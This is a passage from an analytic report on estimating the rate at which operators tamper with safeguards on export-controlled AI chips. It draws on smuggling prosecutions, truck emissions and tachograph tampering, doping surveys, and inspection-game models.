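Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 169,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its dealer model on CNAS's, including the range of sales per dealer. An error in the CNAS assumptions could affect all three.

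NVIDIA has disputed that chip diversion is a serious problem. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By October 2026, in a statement that Infobae reported, the company accepted that authorities and journalists had found some diversion but called the amount insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

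That statement is about known cases, so it does not contradict an estimate of hidden ones. It is harder to reconcile with the alleged diversion, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. NVIDIA could reply that most of the allegations are unproven. Whether known diversion is significant depends almost entirely on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Without them, the remaining 30,000 H100-equivalents are less than 3% of China's legal and domestic supply.

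### What happened when inspectors came

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment in the Supermicro case, which a court unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that two people at an American server maker and an outside broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers and pose as their final user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The scheme allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of them to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

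Prosecutors did not name the server maker, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it too.

The allegations about inspections are the most relevant to tampering. According to the Department of Justice, the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines they had already shipped to China. They showed replicas to the server maker's auditors in August 2025 and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the contractor and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

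*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which cites the indictment, dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025. It adds that one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough space for the servers.

These remain allegations against two of the three defendants. The contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

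If the allegations are true, a smuggling operation that faced inspections spent money and effort on deceiving the inspectors with replicas and continued to operate. Showing replicas to an inspector is not tampering with a governed chip, and it would fail against an electronic check because a non-working replica cannot respond to an attestation request. The smugglers would have needed a technical way to fake the responses, or would have had to explain why thousands of chips had stopped responding.

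The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while NVIDIA found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Some of these chips could have been in storage or at sites that NVIDIA did not visit.

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement on their investigation of Megaspeed but announced no charges. The company says it complies with the law, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The same article relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving NVIDIA chips for eight months after NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. A verifier that counts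 operators by company name could therefore count one operator twice, or lose track of one that buys through a subsidiary.

The two cases give a rough affected share for diversion: at most 37% for Megaspeed and at least 20% by value for Company-1, though prosecutors claim that most of Company-1's servers went to China. Both figures are probably higher than average, because journalists and prosecutors concentrate on large cases. Even so, they suggest that a company set up or used for smuggling diverts a large part of its stock.

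### Why failed inspections overstate the rate

Governments could also get data from *end-use checks*, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security checks buyers of chips and other commercial goods with military uses. The State Department's Blue Lantern program checks buyers of American arms. If officials chose buyers at random, the share of failed checks would directly estimate the diversion rate, apart from violations that inspectors missed.

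Officials usually inspect buyers who look suspicious, because they have few inspectors and want to catch smugglers. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after the department's monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity, and visited in June 2025. Private checks are targeted too. Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1 as its purchases grew, and NVIDIA inspected another buyer because of the size of a $120 million order.

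Checking only the most suspicious buyers can greatly overstate the diversion rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 foreign buyers, or 2%, are diverting chips. Officials check the 50 most suspicious buyers and find that 10 of them are diverting. The failure rate among those checked is 20%, ten times the true rate for all buyers. To correct for this, the verifier would need to know how good officials are at picking suspects, which it could learn only by also checking buyers who did not look suspicious. The 10 confirmed cases do show that at least 1% of all buyers are diverting chips.

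Deception pushes the figure in the opposite direction. If the Commerce Department's inspectors had accepted the dummy servers as real, its records would show a successful check. Prosecutions don't provide a rate either. The joint statement on Megaspeed says that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many buyers could have smuggled chips.

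### From diversion to tampering

An operator might tamper with governed chips because it wants to divert them or for some other reason. The probability of tampering is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(tampers) = P(would divert) × P(tampers, if it would divert) + P(would not divert) × P(tampers, if it would not divert)

"Would divert" means the operator would have diverted chips if they had no safeguard. The export-control record provides an estimate of that probability, but almost no direct evidence about either conditional probability.

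A safeguard that stops a smuggler once may not deter another attempt. The Department of Justice describes an alleged scheme in which a buyer ordered servers for a supposed customer in Thailand in October 2023. The chip manufacturer could not verify the customer, and the purchase fell through. Gerut puts the order at $170 million. The check seems to have stopped the shipment, but the people behind it allegedly tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company and failed again.

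The smuggler could also divert the chip and let it stop reporting. This would be attractive if nobody could switch the chip off remotely and the buyer in China did not care about the missing reports. The intermediary has more to lose, because a group of chips that stopped reporting could prompt an inspection and end its supply. An intermediary that hoped to stay in business would therefore have a reason to tamper with the chips so that their reports looked normal.

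Smugglers' past methods are a poor guide to whether they could tamper with governed chips. CNAS found that they disguised shipments as tea or toys. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes workers who allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fake company and declared the GPUs as generic computer parts. These tricks needed no engineering skill and often worked. With billions of dollars at stake, some smugglers could hire engineers if simple methods stopped working, but nobody knows how many would succeed against a well-designed safeguard.

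A license check like the one Congressman Foster plans to propose would make an unlicensed chip useless, so a smuggler would have to tamper with it or give up.

Take Epoch AI's 3% as the share of chips that operators would divert, and assume that 10% of would-be diverters tamper when they meet a safeguard. The 10% is a guess. Assume also that tamperers alter the same share of their chips as they would have diverted, and leave out tampering for other reasons for now. In the invented fleet of a million governed chips, operators would want to divert 30,000 and would tamper with 3,000, or 3 in 1,000. The table shows the result for other guesses, using the same test as before (92% detection and 0.5% false alarms):

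| Chance that a would-be diverter tampers | Tampered chips | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 36% |
| 50% | 15,000 | 74% |

Epoch AI's 90% interval corresponds to 1.3% to 7.3% of the world's stock, a factor of less than 6, whereas the guesses in the table differ by a factor of 50. A better count of smuggled chips would therefore improve the prior less than evidence about how smugglers respond to safeguards would.

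The 3% may not fit a governed fleet. The world's stock includes chips in American data centers whose owners have little reason to send them to China, so the smuggled share of exported chips is probably higher. Smuggling also changes quickly when the rules change, so a rate from 2024 and 2025 could soon be out of date. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because of the restriction on the H20.

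We can use the affected share to convert the result into an operator rate. If each diverting operator diverts 37% of its chips, as Megaspeed may have done, and 3% of all chips are diverted, then about 8% of operators are diverting chips. In the invented fleet, that is 4 of the 50 operators, each diverting about 7,400 of its 20,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures cover two years, so about 4% of operators would start diverting each year. If 10% of those tamper, the operator rate is 0.4% a year, and the chance that at least one of the 50 operators starts tampering in a given year is 18%.

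With Epoch AI's full interval and guesses from 1% to 50%, the operator rate could be from about 0.02% to 5% a year. This range overlaps with the 0.2% to 10% range from arms control, but the assumptions behind both are too loose for the overlap to confirm either.

These figures leave out operators that would never smuggle a chip but might tamper with one for another reason. Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in foreign data centers without breaking American rules, so cloud providers had little need to hide Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict these rentals, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Under the rule, suppliers must get a license to export chips if they know that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies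 based in China or certain other countries.

If a safeguard made chips report their usage, a cloud provider that wanted to keep a large Chinese customer might falsify the reports without moving any chips. Smuggling estimates would miss this tampering. If 1 in 200 of the operators that would never smuggle falsified reports each year, they would outnumber the smugglers who tamper at the 0.4% rate.

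## Inferring the rate from tampering with other regulated devices

The record on trucks contains many people who altered a control built into their own equipment. The records on chip smuggling and nuclear treaties contain few, because smuggled chips rarely carried a safeguard and states that cheated on the treaties mostly worked away from the inspected sites. A modern diesel truck has exhaust controls that cost its owner money and take time to repair, and in Europe it also has a recorder of driving hours. The owner can gain by defeating either, much as an operator could gain by defeating a safeguard on its chips. Like a chip verifier, a truck inspector who finds a control not working has to work out whether it broke or was sabotaged.

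### Exhaust controls

The largest count comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that 557,478 heavy diesel pickups lost their emissions controls to tampering between 2009 and 2019. That is about 15% of the 3.8 million such trucks registered in the US in 2016 that were new enough to have had the controls.

The EPA based this number on sales records, not truck inspections. Its staff analyzed records from 26 companies that deal in software and parts for removing the controls. They counted each software sale as one truck, since sellers usually lock a copy to a single vehicle. The recorded sales came to 352,109 trucks, or 9%. For products known only through distributors' records, the staff assumed that those records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales and scaled the numbers up. More than a third of the estimate depends on these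 assumed percentages.

The EPA warns that the result is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. The result leaves out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data, and all trucks whose owners altered the software but kept the hardware working. But the agency studied heavy pickups because tampering seemed especially common among them. The 15% is also 11 years of tampering as a share of a single year's fleet. Spread evenly over those years, it is about 1.3% of trucks a year.

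In roadside checks in 2018, German officials examined the exhaust treatment on around 13,000 trucks and found 300 defective, according to *Germany finds truckers cheating to hide emissions* (2019). From August that year they also recorded the cause, and 84 of the next 132 defects (64%) were deliberate. If that share held all year, about 1.5% of the checked trucks had been sabotaged. A device to switch off the treatment cost about 100 euros.

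Danish inspectors drive behind trucks to measure the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust, a method called plume chasing. Færdselsstyrelsen's *Evaluering af plume chasing-teknologien som led i udvælgelsen af køretøjer til vejsidesyn* (2022), an evaluation by the Danish road traffic authority, covers 1,106 trucks, of which 12% were high emitters. Inspectors judged 89% of the high emitters they stopped to be defective and suspected tampering in 11%. If none of the other trucks had been tampered with, the rate of suspected tampering across the whole group was about 1.3%, close to the German figure.

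A failed exhaust control was attributed to deliberate tampering 64% of the time in Germany and 11% in Denmark. Some of the gap may come from how inspectors classify cases. Danish inspectors do not have to establish tampering, and pass their suspicions to the police. Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing*, explain that defects and tampering often occur together, because operators tamper with the electronics to keep a truck running after a part fails. In most of their surveys, a truck with both counted as tampered. Counting it as defective instead would lower the tampering rate even if truckers tampered just as often.

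A verifier of governed chips would have the same trouble with an operator that bypassed a faulty safeguard to get its chips working again. This is tampering, even if the operator did not want to break the underlying rule. The transport news site Trans.info, writing about a proposed Dutch law, reports that many hauliers disable exhaust treatment as a precaution against breakdowns. A chip safeguard that often shut down working chips could likewise lead otherwise honest operators to tamper.

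Rates also vary a great deal between places and years. Schmidt and colleagues measured 4,969 heavy vehicles in six countries. In 2023 the share with suspicious or high emissions was 8% in Germany, 34% in Slovakia and 41% in Czechia. Germany's share had been around 28% in 2019. These figures count defects as well as tampering, so they are not tampering rates, but the researchers link the differences partly to how strictly each country enforces its rules. A rate from German trucks would probably be a poor estimate for Czech trucks, and a worse one for chips.

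### Tachographs and the choice of what to inspect

A *tachograph* records how long a truck driver has been driving and resting. Drivers and hauliers who falsify its records can keep a truck on the road beyond the legal limit. In 2015, German officials checked the tachograph records of 22,000 trucks and found signs of manipulation on 5,533, or 25%, according to the European Transport Safety Council's article *HGVs* (2016). The rate in Britain was much lower. According to official figures relayed by the freight company Freightlink, 223,000 roadside checks in the year to March 2017 found about 400 drivers (0.18%) using devices that switched off the tachograph.

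German truckers were probably not 140 times more dishonest. The British number covers only one kind of device, while the German number covers any sign of manipulation on trucks that officials had stopped specifically to examine the tachograph. Some of those signs may have come from carelessness. In a Europe-wide police operation that Trans.info describes, officers recorded 5,520 cases of badly managed tachographs separately from cases of manipulation.

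The failure rate also depends on how inspectors choose trucks. A European Union (2006) directive requires member states to organize these roadside checks by "a random rotation system". But during a recent week of inspections by the European Labour Authority, officers targeted trucks, partly with a reader that screens newer tachographs remotely as trucks drive past, according to Trans.info. The failure rate among targeted trucks overstates the rate for all trucks, as with checks on suspicious chip buyers.

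In a small test of random checks, the Danish authority's inspectors spent two weeks stopping every truck of the newest emissions class for which they had a valid exhaust reading, whether the reading was high or low. Of 82 trucks, 18 (22%) had a faulty or manipulated exhaust system. Seven of those 18 had given readings below the limit, so inspectors who stopped only trucks with high readings would have missed them. The estimated detection probability of plume chasing is therefore about 61% (11 of 18), with a wide margin of error because the sample is so small. This probability could not have been estimated from the 1,106 screenings alone, because nobody examined the trucks that passed.

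All 18 trucks with problems had driven more than 350,000 kilometers, and none of the 29 trucks below that distance had any. If chip safeguards wear out in a similar way, a verifier that tested only new chips would underestimate its false alarm rate for old ones.

### Doping and the cases that tests miss

Roadside checks cannot show how much tampering inspectors fail to recognize. Doping in sport gives a better idea of how large the undetected share can be, because researchers have anonymously surveyed athletes at events that also had drug tests. Doping does not involve a regulated device, so it is evidence about the discovery rate rather than the tampering rate.

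Laboratory tests find few dopers. According to the *Activity Report 2025* (2026) of AFLD, the French anti-doping agency, 0.78% of samples worldwide were positive in 2024. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. According to the University of Tübingen, biological tests were positive in 0.5% of cases at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games.

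The survey used *randomized response*, a method that adds chance to each answer so that nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw the answer but not the birthday, so they did not know which question the athlete had answered.

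They could still estimate the total. Suppose 900 athletes take part (an invented example). About a third of them, 300, get the birthday question, and half of those, 150, answer yes. If the researchers count 390 yeses altogether, the other 240 must come from the 600 athletes who got the doping question:

(390 − 150) ÷ 600 = 40%

The protection is only partial. In this example, 360 of the 900 athletes have doped, and 300 of them answer yes. The other 90 yes answers come from clean athletes who were given the birthday question, so 77% of the athletes who answer yes have doped. An athlete who works this out may answer no regardless of the instructions.

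Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, argue that the 2018 estimates may be too high. Researchers had also tried a different anonymous method at the same two events, in which they gave athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. From these answers, Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 21.2% of athletes had doped at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. They also estimated that about a third of respondents at the World Championships had not followed the instructions. They note that most other surveys of this type put doping between 0 and 25%.

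In reply, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, point to a control question about dietary supplements. The five-statement method found that 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games used them, whereas other research suggests about 70%. They suspect that athletes lost count of the true statements. When they allow for undercounting, the same answers imply that at least 37% and 40% of athletes at the two events had doped. This model fits the Pan-Arab data better than the original model but the World Championships data worse, so the dispute remains unsettled. Still, the supplement result makes the low estimates hard to trust. The 2018 paper cautiously estimated from its survey that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped.

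Even the lowest estimates are 42 times the share of positive tests at the World Championships and 3 times the share at the Pan-Arab Games. With the 2018 estimates, the multiples are 87 and 16. Timing explains part of the gap, since the survey asked about a whole year and many drugs leave the body within days or weeks. For comparison, Epoch AI assumed a discovery rate of about 25% for chip smuggling, which implies a multiple of 4.

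Testing everybody would not remove the gap either. At the 2011 World Championships, officials took blood from every athlete. But *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* analyzed the samples using strict criteria to avoid accusing clean athletes, even though those criteria would miss some dopers.

A verifier could not copy the 2018 survey design directly, because with 50 operators and a true tampering rate of 2% among them, its margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Surveying data-center technicians would provide more answers, but it would measure the share of technicians who had tampered, and several of those technicians might work for the same operator.

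### The cases side by side

The closest hardware comparison to governed chips is the limiter NVIDIA introduced on consumer graphics cards in February 2021 to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. Outsiders had fully defeated it by May 2022, about 15 months later, but there is no count of how many owners got around it.

| Case | Rate | Unit | Ease of tampering | Penalty | Random checks? |
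|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US diesel pickups, 2009–2019 | 9% to 15% in total | Trucks on the register | Software and parts on sale online | Up to $4,819 per act for an individual | No checks; sales records |
| German exhaust treatment, 2018 | About 1.5% | Trucks checked | Device for about €100 | Set by national law | Unclear |
| Danish exhaust treatment, 2021–2022 | About 1.3% suspected | Trucks measured | Similar devices | Set by national law | No; inspectors stopped high emitters |
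| German tachographs, 2015 | 25% with signs of manipulation | Trucks checked | Unclear | Set by national law | Unclear |
| British tachographs, 2016–2017 | 0.18%, one type of device | Roadside checks | Add-on device | Set by national law | Unclear |
| NVIDIA mining limiter, 2021–2022 | No count | Graphics cards | Defeated in about 15 months | None in law | No checks |
| Doping at two events, 2011 | 0.5% and 3.6% in tests; 11% to 57% in surveys | Tests; athletes | Varies by drug | Bans, some of four years or more | No; athletes could decline the survey |

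The rates in the table cover different periods and use different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. The low British and high German figures for tachographs also rest on the definitions that differ most. For exhaust treatment, where the definitions are closer, inspectors found or suspected tampering on 1% to 2% of trucks, and the doping record suggests that they may have missed many more.

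### Many truck owners, few chip operators

Trucks have many owners, who can share cheap tampering methods. In the EPA's data, 28 companies made the products that removed emissions controls from more than half a million pickups, so owners didn't have to develop their own. Governed chips will mostly be held by a few large operators. Fifty operators are a poor market for a mass-produced device, so each would probably have to pay for its own engineering. That pushes the tampering rate among operators below the rate among truck owners.

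Closer monitoring lowers the rate further. The EPA concentrates on companies that make and sell the products, so an individual owner faces little risk. Schmidt and colleagues add that Europe's regular vehicle inspections do not yet measure nitrogen oxides. A governed chip, however, might report every day, and an operator caught tampering could lose its supply of chips. A formal comparison of gain and penalty requires a model of incentives, but losing that supply is clearly a stronger deterrent than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

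Sport offers tentative support for the effect of monitoring. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in sports that the American anti-doping agency rates as high-risk than in others, and suggests that heavier testing in those sports may have reduced it. Alternatively, the agency may have misjudged which sports are high-risk.

Concentration has the opposite effect on the number of chips involved. The EPA found that the engine maker Cummins had installed illegal defeat devices on more than 600,000 pickups. That is more trucks than the 557,478 in the EPA's 2020 estimate, which covers only tampering that used products the agency had investigated. Volkswagen rigged about half a million cars in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. Both companies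 were manufacturers rather than owners, but they were large firms under regular government supervision, and they cheated on whole product lines. An operator with 20,000 identical chips could likewise tamper with all of them once it had a method that worked on one, so the affected share could be close to 100%.

Large operators also have more to gain than a trucker who saves on repairs, and they compete directly with each other, as elite athletes do. Ulrich and colleagues suggest that doping was more common at their two events than in other surveys because international competition is fiercer. Some AI companies might feel similar pressure if they believed their rivals were evading a limit on computing power.

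The advantage of having few operators would shrink if somebody began selling a working method. The operator rate would then jump for all of them at once. Suppose that operators tamper at a rate of 0.2% a year when no method is in circulation and 10% when one is, and that the chance of a method circulating in any year is 1 in 10 (all invented figures). The average operator rate is:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.2% a year

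If the 50 operators in the invented fleet each tampered independently at a rate of 1.2%, the chance of at least one case in a year would be 45%. If tampering depends on a shared method, that chance falls to about 19%, but around five operators tamper in a year when the method is circulating. The 1.2% average is then about six times too high for an ordinary year and more than eight times too low for a year with the method in circulation. A verifier that learned that a working method was for sale would therefore have reason to raise its prior for every operator before any chip had failed a test.

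## Deriving the rate from incentives

The tampering rates for truckers, smugglers and governments depended on what each group stood to gain and lose. Operators of governed chips face different stakes. If tampering is a choice, its probability should depend on whether the gains outweigh the losses, so a verifier can try to estimate the rate directly from those stakes.

An operator that cares only about expected profit will tamper if:

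G > C + p × L

Here G is the gain from tampering, C is the cost of defeating the safeguard, p is the chance that the verifier catches the operator, and L is what the operator then loses. The expected penalty is p × L. Coe and Vaynman's condition for secret arming has a similar structure, where the penalty is losing the treaty's rewards.

This approach can cover situations with no precedent. If a new law doubled the penalty, the verifier could double L and recalculate without waiting for cases.

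### What an operator could gain

The best-documented gain is the markup on smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts resale prices at roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges, and gives both prices for two batches. In one, about 2,000 chips cost $50 million and resold for $103 million, a markup of about $26,000 per chip. In the other, 4,800 chips cost $180 million and resold for $230 million, or about $10,000 more per chip.

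*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that smuggling expenses would reduce the computing power a buyer gets per dollar by 3% if smugglers used cloud providers as fronts, or by 20% if they used shell companies. To break even, a smuggler would have to charge about 3% or 25% above the normal price, respectively. The first batch's markup of 106% leaves a large profit either way, but the second's markup of 28% leaves almost none for a smuggler using shell companies.

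The markup is an upper limit on what tampering itself adds. If an operator could sell its chips with the safeguard untouched, tampering would only help it avoid inspectors for longer.

An operator might instead keep its chips and tamper with them to escape a limit on their use, and so gain computing power. If it could get the same power elsewhere, the gain is worth no more than the price of that alternative. Smuggled chips in both batches sold for around $50,000 each. There is no such ceiling for an operator that can't buy more chips at any price. Governments may also worry about their rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, which is very hard to express in dollars.

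### What tampering could cost

Defeating a safeguard involves a fixed cost to find a working method and a further cost for each chip. A software method may be expensive to find but almost free to repeat. A physical attack also takes equipment and skilled labor for every chip, and it may ruin some chips. Baker and colleagues expect safeguards on chips to remain "circumventable" until research advances substantially, so the cost of defeating them may be lowest in the first years of a scheme.

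Outsiders can badly misjudge how hard evasion is. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers aiming for large quantities could move about 5,500 advanced chips to China in 2025. Their 95% interval ran from 150 to 200,000, and their estimate took into account a sense that smuggling is harder than it seems from afar. Epoch AI's later median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 chips.

The penalty could include fines, prison and the loss of future chips. Governments can also restrict a suspected operator's chip supply. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. The loss of supply isn't certain, though, since Megaspeed's subsidiary reportedly kept receiving chips.

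Suppose an operator with 20,000 chips in the invented fleet would gain $20,000 for each chip it tampers with. It would pay $5 million to develop a method and $500 per chip to apply it. If caught, it would lose $200 million in future business. These figures are invented, although the gain lies between the two markups. The example uses Epoch AI's 25% discovery rate for smuggling as the chance of being caught.

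| Chips tampered with | Gain | Cost of tampering | Expected penalty | Gain ÷ total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 million | $5.05 million | $50 million | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $5.5 million | $50 million | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $10 million | $50 million | 3.3 |

Tampering becomes profitable at about 2,800 chips, or 14% of the operator's stock. An operator facing a large fixed penalty therefore has reason either to leave the safeguard alone or to tamper on a large scale. This result provides information about the affected share, f, that the treaty record could not supply.

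The result depends on the form of the penalty. With a 25% chance of being caught, a fine of $80,000 per chip would cancel the $20,000 gain per chip, however many chips were involved. Large-scale tampering may also be easier to detect. If the verifier were certain to catch an operator that tampered with 10,000 chips, the total cost would be $210 million and tampering would no longer be profitable.

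### Turning the condition into a probability

The condition gives a yes or no for each operator, but the verifier doesn't know the operator's payoffs. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) combined statistical risk analysis with game theory to deal with intelligent opponents. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. The analyst writes down the decision from the opponent's point of view and assigns a probability distribution to every quantity she is unsure of. A computer draws a value for each quantity, finds the opponent's best choice, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which the opponent attacks is the estimated probability of an attack.

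For chips, the computer would draw values for G, C, p and L and check the condition. If tampering was worthwhile in 230 of 10,000 runs, the estimated operator rate would be 2.3%.

A simple version needs no computer. Let R be the gain divided by the total expected cost, so that tampering pays when R is above 1. Suppose R has a median of 0.1, which means that a typical operator's expected cost is ten times its gain. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithm of R is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The mean of the logarithm is then −1, and tampering pays when the logarithm is above 0, which is 1/s standard deviations above the mean. The operator rate is:

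q = 1 − Φ(1/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Standard deviation (s) | 90% interval for R | Operator rate (q) | Chance that at least one of 50 operators tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.03 to 0.35 | 0.13% | 7% |
| 1/2 | 0.015 to 0.66 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.002 to 4.4 | 16% | over 99.9% |

The operator rate changes by a factor of more than 100 across the rows, even though the median is the same in each. Halving or doubling the median with s fixed at 1/2 changes the rate less, to about 0.5% or 8%. The verifier's assumption about the spread therefore matters more than its best guess about the payoffs. The median of 0.1 is only an illustration, since changing the number of chips was enough to move R from 0.04 to 3.3 in the earlier example.

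A verifier could estimate the spread in R from the spreads in the gain, the discovery rate and the penalty. If the attack costs little compared with the expected penalty, R is roughly G ÷ (p × L), and the variance of its logarithm is the sum of the variances of the logarithms of G, p and L, assuming their errors are independent. If $10,000 to $26,000 is a 90% interval for the gain per chip, and Epoch AI's 10% to 80% is one for the discovery rate, the standard deviations of their base-10 logarithms are 0.12 and 0.27. For the penalty, a 90% interval whose top is 30 times its bottom (a guess) gives 0.45. The combined standard deviation is 0.54, which gives an operator rate of 3.2%. The penalty contributes about 70% of the variance, so under these assumptions the verifier would learn most by finding out what operators think they would lose.

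As s increases, the formula's estimated tampering rate approaches 50% regardless of the median. A verifier that knew almost nothing about operators' payoffs would therefore conclude that nearly half of operators tamper, even though its ignorance is not evidence of tampering.

The last column of the table assumes that s describes differences between operators. If s instead reflected only uncertainty about something they share, such as the cost of an attack, tampering would be profitable for all 50 or for none, and the chance of at least one case would be 2.3% instead of 68%. The rate also doesn't necessarily accumulate over time, because an operator that finds tampering unprofitable this year will probably find it unprofitable next year too.

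*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the method on 96 people in Spain in April 2019. The participants forecast whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. They gave a direct probability for each event. They also estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act, and how likely success was.

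A strict rule, under which the person acts whenever the second number exceeds the first, gave worse forecasts than the direct guesses. Adversarial risk analysis, which allows for errors in both numbers, gave better forecasts, but about half of them were less accurate than always answering 50%. (The paper's formula for this method divides by the variance where it should divide by the standard deviation.)

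The improvement came partly from moving poorly informed guesses toward 50%, which would make estimates of rare events less accurate. The multinomial logit, another formula that beat direct guessing, cannot give a probability below 27% on the experiment's scale. The test therefore supports allowing for uncertainty about payoffs, but provides little evidence on whether the method can distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 2% rate.

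### When the rate depends on the verifier

So far the chance of being caught has been a fixed number, but it depends on how often the verifier chooses to inspect, which may depend on how much tampering the verifier expects. Inspection games model both sides' choices together. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s and covers its later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring.

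This example has one verifier and one operator, and assumes that an inspection always reveals tampering and never raises a false alarm. All figures are invented. An inspection costs the verifier $20,000 and prevents the $1 million of harm that tampering would otherwise do. An operator that tampers gains $2 million if it is not inspected and loses $38 million if it is.

| | Operator complies | Operator tampers |
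|---|---|---|
| **Verifier inspects** | Verifier −$20,000; operator 0 | Verifier −$20,000; operator −$38 million |
| **Verifier does not inspect** | Verifier 0; operator 0 | Verifier −$1 million; operator +$2 million |

No fixed pair of choices by the operator and the verifier is stable. If the operator always complied, the verifier would stop inspecting to save money, and the operator would then start to tamper. If the operator always tampered, the verifier would always inspect, and the operator would stop. In the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its own behavior alone, both choose at random.

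Let x be the chance that the operator tampers. The verifier expects to lose $20,000 if it inspects and x × $1 million if it doesn't. It is willing to do either only if the two are equal:

x = 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2%

The operator is indifferent between tampering and complying when the verifier inspects 5% of the time, because the expected gain from tampering (95% of $2 million) then equals the expected loss (5% of $38 million).

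The tampering rate therefore depends only on the verifier's payoffs. If the operator's gain doubled to $4 million, the verifier would inspect about 9.5% of the time, and the operator would still tamper 2% of the time. This contradicts the simple condition, in which a larger gain makes tampering more likely. If undetected tampering did $10 million of harm, the tampering rate would fall to 0.2%, because the verifier would be willing to inspect at a lower probability of tampering.

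Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, compared a similar model with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so fines should exactly pay for the inspectors. Avenhaus writes that inspectors checked passengers roughly as often as the model predicted. But the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost, so inspectors were catching about half as many fare dodgers as the model predicted. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognized and avoided the inspectors, and that passengers differed from one another more than the model allowed.

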